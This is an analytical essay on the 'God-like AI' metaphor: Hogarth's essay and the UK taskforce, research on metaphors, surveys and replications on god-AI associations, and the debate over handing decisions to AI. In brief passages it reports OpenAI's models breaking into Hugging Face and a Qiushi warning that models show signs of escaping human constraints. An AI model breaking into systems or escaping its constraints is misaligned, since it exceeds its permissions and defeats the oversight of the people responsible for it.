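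### Hogarth's essay and the British taskforce

In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic. Hogarth (2023) renamed AGI "God-like AI" because he thought the abbreviation did not capture how enormous it would be. He described a superintelligent computer that develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He wrote that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

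The new name changed the claim as well as the tone. Earlier in the essay, Hogarth had explained that AGI usually means a computer that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a person can. People could still understand such a machine and switch it off. Hogarth later acknowledged the difference when he wrote that much of the debate depended on whether AGI would be "God-like" or merely "human level", but by then he had been using one name for both.

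His proposals were more precise than his vocabulary. Experts who wanted to build such a machine would have to work on what he called the Island, a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Attempts anywhere else would be illegal, and nobody could sell the result until it was provably safe. His model was Cern, the particle physics laboratory that governments run jointly. He also wanted governments to regulate access to the most advanced chips, and to question AI executives under oath about their timelines and the security problems they had found.

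Readers argued about the phrase almost immediately. When a LessWrong user reposted the essay, one commenter complained that "God-like AI" was sensational and gave critics an easy target. Another replied that it referred to powers people have traditionally given to gods, not to an actual God. This is the functional comparison, but newspaper readers would have had to infer it themselves.

On 18 June the British government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair a new AI Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce would carry out safety research before an international summit later that year.

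The order of events doesn't show that the phrase got Hogarth the job. The announcement doesn't mention the essay, but it does cite the annual report on AI that he had co-written since 2018, his companies and his visiting professorship at University College London. The government had committed the £100 million in April, the month the essay came out, and spending decisions of that size usually take longer than a few weeks. In March, more than 1,800 people, including Hogarth, had also signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. If the essay did impress somebody in Downing Street, its arguments or Hogarth's contacts may have been the reason. Only the people who chose him, or their records, could show whether the word "God-like" made a difference.

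The policy was also much milder than the essay. The taskforce would study AI systems, and companies had agreed to give it early or priority access to their models, but the policy didn't outlaw anyone else's research. The term "foundation model" in the taskforce's name is a metaphor from building, not religion, and it makes AI sound solid enough for other people to build on safely.

*Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public arena handles risk, describes how the question of whether AI threatens humanity reached the White House and Downing Street before the November summit. It also reports that critics say claims of such a threat "sound closer to a religion than research". Calling the machine godlike makes that criticism easier to believe, even if the argument itself isn't religious.

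### How a metaphor can steer a debate

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "pollutant", in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He thinks metaphors can affect policy at five stages, by influencing what engineers build, which academics study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials understand those problems, and how courts apply the law.

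The American military, for example, spent more than a decade treating the internet as a "space" to fight in, like land, sea and air. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. The other side compares them to an inspector who measures paintings and takes nothing away. A judge who accepts the first comparison is much more likely to find copyright infringement.

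These effects have limits. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The virus group was more likely to recommend measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred tougher policing, and the metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

Maas lists "god-like AI" beside "demon" as a supernatural entity, and thinks the term draws policymakers' attention to a force beyond human understanding or control. Other comparisons suggest what a government could do. If AI is a product, officials can write safety standards, and if it is a weapon, they can try to stop it from spreading. Comparing AI to a god tends to hide the places where a government could intervene, because a god has no manufacturer or suppliers and needs no electricity. Hogarth's most practical idea, controlling the chips, works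 only because the machine he feared would need them.

Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is true of a bare comparison, but the conclusions people draw from it can be wrong. He warns elsewhere in the review that analogies may lead people to attribute characteristics to a technology that it doesn't have. Anyone who concludes that no law could restrain the machine only because it is called "godlike" has made this mistake.

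### What people already associate with gods

Some people compare AI to a god without anyone suggesting it. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how about 12,000 Americans completed the sentence "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024. About 1 per cent (141 people) compared it to a god, while roughly 10 per cent chose a tool and another 10 per cent a brain. The share choosing a god rose over the period. People who chose a god tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it, even after accounting for age, sex, ethnicity and how often they used AI.

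Hogarth meant the word to frighten people, but these respondents mostly seem to have meant it as praise, which should worry anyone who uses it as a warning. But the study can't show that the metaphor caused the trust, because people who already trusted AI may have chosen a flattering comparison. One respondent described a deity with enough data to make decisions on a grand scale but without the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair.

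Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, looked for a connection between gods and AI or robots that people might not put into words. They asked 76 psychology students in France how they felt about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals, using questions adapted from a scale of attitudes towards God. One item asked whether the student could trust the entity "to protect you and take care of you". The students had very similar attitudes to AI and robots, and these were closer to their attitudes to gods than to their attitudes to humans. The link with gods was much stronger for anger and disappointment than for trust and other positive feelings, so the students hardly saw AI as a loving protector.

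The second experiment measured how quickly 49 volunteers could decide whether a string of letters was a real word. Before each string, a phrase such as "divine entities" or "artificial entities" flashed on a screen for a quarter of a second. Half of the real words were religious, such as "sanctuary". People usually recognise a word faster if they have just seen something related to it.

| Phrase flashed first | Average time for neutral words | Average time for religious words | Difference |
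|---|---|---|---|
| Divine entities | 662 ms | 603 ms | 59 ms |
| Artificial entities | 652 ms | 593 ms | 59 ms |
| Natural entities | 653 ms | 645 ms | 8 ms |
| Control phrase | 662 ms | 660 ms | 2 ms |

"Artificial entities" sped up responses to religious words as much as "divine entities" did, a surprisingly large effect. But both samples were small, and Spatola and Urbanska suggest that their volunteers may instead have been sorting things into "like me" and "not like me", with gods and robots both in the second group. Adding ghosts or multinational companies to the test would help distinguish the two explanations. Nobody in either experiment read a description of AI as godlike, so the results concern associations people already had.

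### Does thinking about God make people trust machines?

A more famous result seemed to show that religion makes people more willing to take a machine's advice. Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. People prompted to think about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters from food to dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright also found a matching pattern in the use of automated financial advisers, in data on 53,563 people from 21 countries.

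Their explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. In the original paper, they also tested whether people accepted AI advice because AI resembles God, in that both can seem mysterious, and found no support for this.

The effect may not exist. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. None of the five effects differed reliably from zero, and the four correlations the entry lists were 0.03 or less. A correlation of 0.03 would mean that thinking about God explained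 less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the result depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. That is possible, and Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments. But an effect that disappears when careful researchers copy the procedure is a poor basis for predicting how the public will react.

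Better evidence links religion with asking machines for moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that the more religious people were, the more often they asked chatbots for such advice. The main link in the analysis was that religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often, including friends and family. Seeing AI as a moral authority came second. The paper also considered whether believers see something divine in the chatbot, noting that chatbots seem to know almost everything and are always available. A survey of this kind can't establish causation, and this one didn't include the word "godlike".

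*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about recent advances either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. The researchers wanted to know whether people think of AI as operating outside the laws of nature, as God does. They considered testing the comparison directly but asked about it indirectly, because prompting people to see AI as God-like might have changed their answers about religion. That was sensible for their purposes, but it meant the study did not measure the effect of calling AI God-like.

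### Fear of the future and concern about the present

O'Sullivan is one of several critics who think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present problems or a benefit. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

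This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear pushes out another, but weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, while a parliamentary committee that spends months on extinction has to postpone other work. The headlines also described a danger to humanity, which a writer can do without mentioning a god.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to raise public concern about AI, argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public action. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death, and find that people are more concerned about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, making the distant danger sound even grander is unlikely to help.

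Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent think development is too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

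Neither poll isolates the effect of the comparison with a god. Someone who fears for human survival may be thinking of a godlike machine, or of terrorists who use an ordinary one to design a virus. The Quinnipiac poll also came the same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and either event could have alarmed people regardless of the comparison.

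Researchers could cheaply test the effect of the word "godlike" by giving people one of three versions of the same article about AI. One version would call the machine "godlike", one would call it "superintelligent" and one would list what it could do. Researchers would then ask readers what the machine would know, whether it would be kind, whether anyone could stop it and what governments should do. If one version raised support for a ban from 50 to 55 per cent, about 1,600 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The questions about kindness would be especially useful, because they would show whether "godlike" leads readers to expect God's goodness as well as God's power.

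### Who should decide

The idea of a benevolent machine ruler reached the news in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

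Anthropic answered that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

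The prediction that people will hand over decisions to machines is easy to confuse with the claim that they should. Good predicted it and dreaded it when he wrote about lemmings. Only the claim that people should do it assumes a benevolent ruler, because it makes sense only if the machine would decide well and on their behalf. Scott Alexander's gardener is a ruler of this kind. Whether the employees Axios described want one depends on what "in many cases" covers, since it could mean a world government or a large number of hospital scanners.

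In Amodei's example of the car, people remain in charge. The passenger chooses the destination and can buy a different make next time, and a regulator can order the manufacturer to fix a fault. But if a government let AI systems set hospital budgets, then decide who gets bail, then set interest rates, it would have handed over a good part of governing, one task at a time. Amodei's requirement of democratic control helps only if elected officials can still reverse the decisions and somebody still knows how to do the work without the AI systems.

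Altman and Wang's position has no benevolent ruler either, but people can be "in charge" and still have very little control. An official who has to approve 500 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. All these companies are also competitors, so each has a commercial reason to look like the one that keeps people in control.

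The phrase "free will" makes the argument sound more theological than it is. Philosophers and theologians generally use the phrase for a person's ability to choose, which even prisoners have. A machine government could instead take away people's authority over their shared affairs, as a human dictator could.

Mustafa Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" is a servant rather than a ruler. Suleyman prefers very capable systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to a single unlimited machine that acts on its own. This is close to Vinge's willing slave, with most of the godlike ability removed. It avoids the problem of a ruler whom nobody can dismiss, but someone must still decide whose interests the system serves when people disagree, as when a patient wants an expensive treatment and an insurer doesn't want to pay for it.

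A warning about AI can be severe without comparing the machine to a god. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi in November 2026, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party is officially atheist, so it would have been odd for its journal to call the machine a god.

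### Replacing the word

A reader can check how much an argument depends on the word "godlike" by replacing it with a testable capability and asking whether the conclusion still follows. The same check works on other grand phrases. It shows which claims need evidence, but not whether the argument is correct.

The hearings Hogarth calls for would work better if legislators asked about specific capabilities instead of a god. An executive could truthfully testify that the company has no plans to build a god. The executive would find it harder to avoid being asked when the company expects a system that can carry out AI research without human help, or what happened the last time a system got out of a test. The case for asking is just as strong, because the public has an interest in the answers whatever anyone calls the machine.

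The Island is more difficult because a criminal law needs a threshold. If lawmakers banned private work on any machine that can do every task a person can, they would outlaw what several large companies say they are trying to build. If they banned only machines that outperform all of humanity together, the law might not apply until it was too late to enforce. The argument for a secure facility holds with either threshold, but the policy's effect depends mostly on which one lawmakers choose, and the term "God-like" obscures that choice.

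Hogarth's claim that the machine could be beyond our control needs more support than the comparison with a god. Many people think of a god as partly a force beyond human control, so the name seems to establish the danger before the argument starts. A machine's ability to do any task a person can doesn't by itself imply a loss of control. That conclusion requires the further steps that Bostrom and Yudkowsky try to supply. Hogarth's phrase "infinite self-improvement" has no testable replacement, although "improving faster than people can check" would be enough for his purposes.

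The critics' arguments should also be judged without the comparison to a god. Hogarth quotes Timnit Gebru's advice to build well-defined systems and "Don't attempt to build a God". The advice still holds without the comparison, since engineers can test a system more thoroughly if they know what it is for. The institute Gebru founded had also dismissed dangerous godlike AI as "hype" that companies use to attract money. That dismissal is reasonable when applied to a god, but much less convincing when applied to a program that can break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did three years later.

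Qiushi's warning can stand as written because researchers can observe whether a system escapes its constraints, but its prediction of an intelligence explosion needs as much support as Good's did. Only part of Suleyman's proposal can stand. Hospitals could test whether a system "diagnoses disease better than any doctor", but "always works in the service of people" is a promise about the machine's goals, and no diagnostic score would show that its makers had kept it.

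The argument for handing government over to a machine is weakened the most. If a machine could predict the effects of new laws far better than any official, that would be an excellent reason to ask for its predictions before voting. It would not be enough to justify letting the machine choose the laws, because voters disagree about what they want as well as about what will happen. For example, a perfect forecast of how a tax would affect pensioners and students doesn't determine which of them should pay it.
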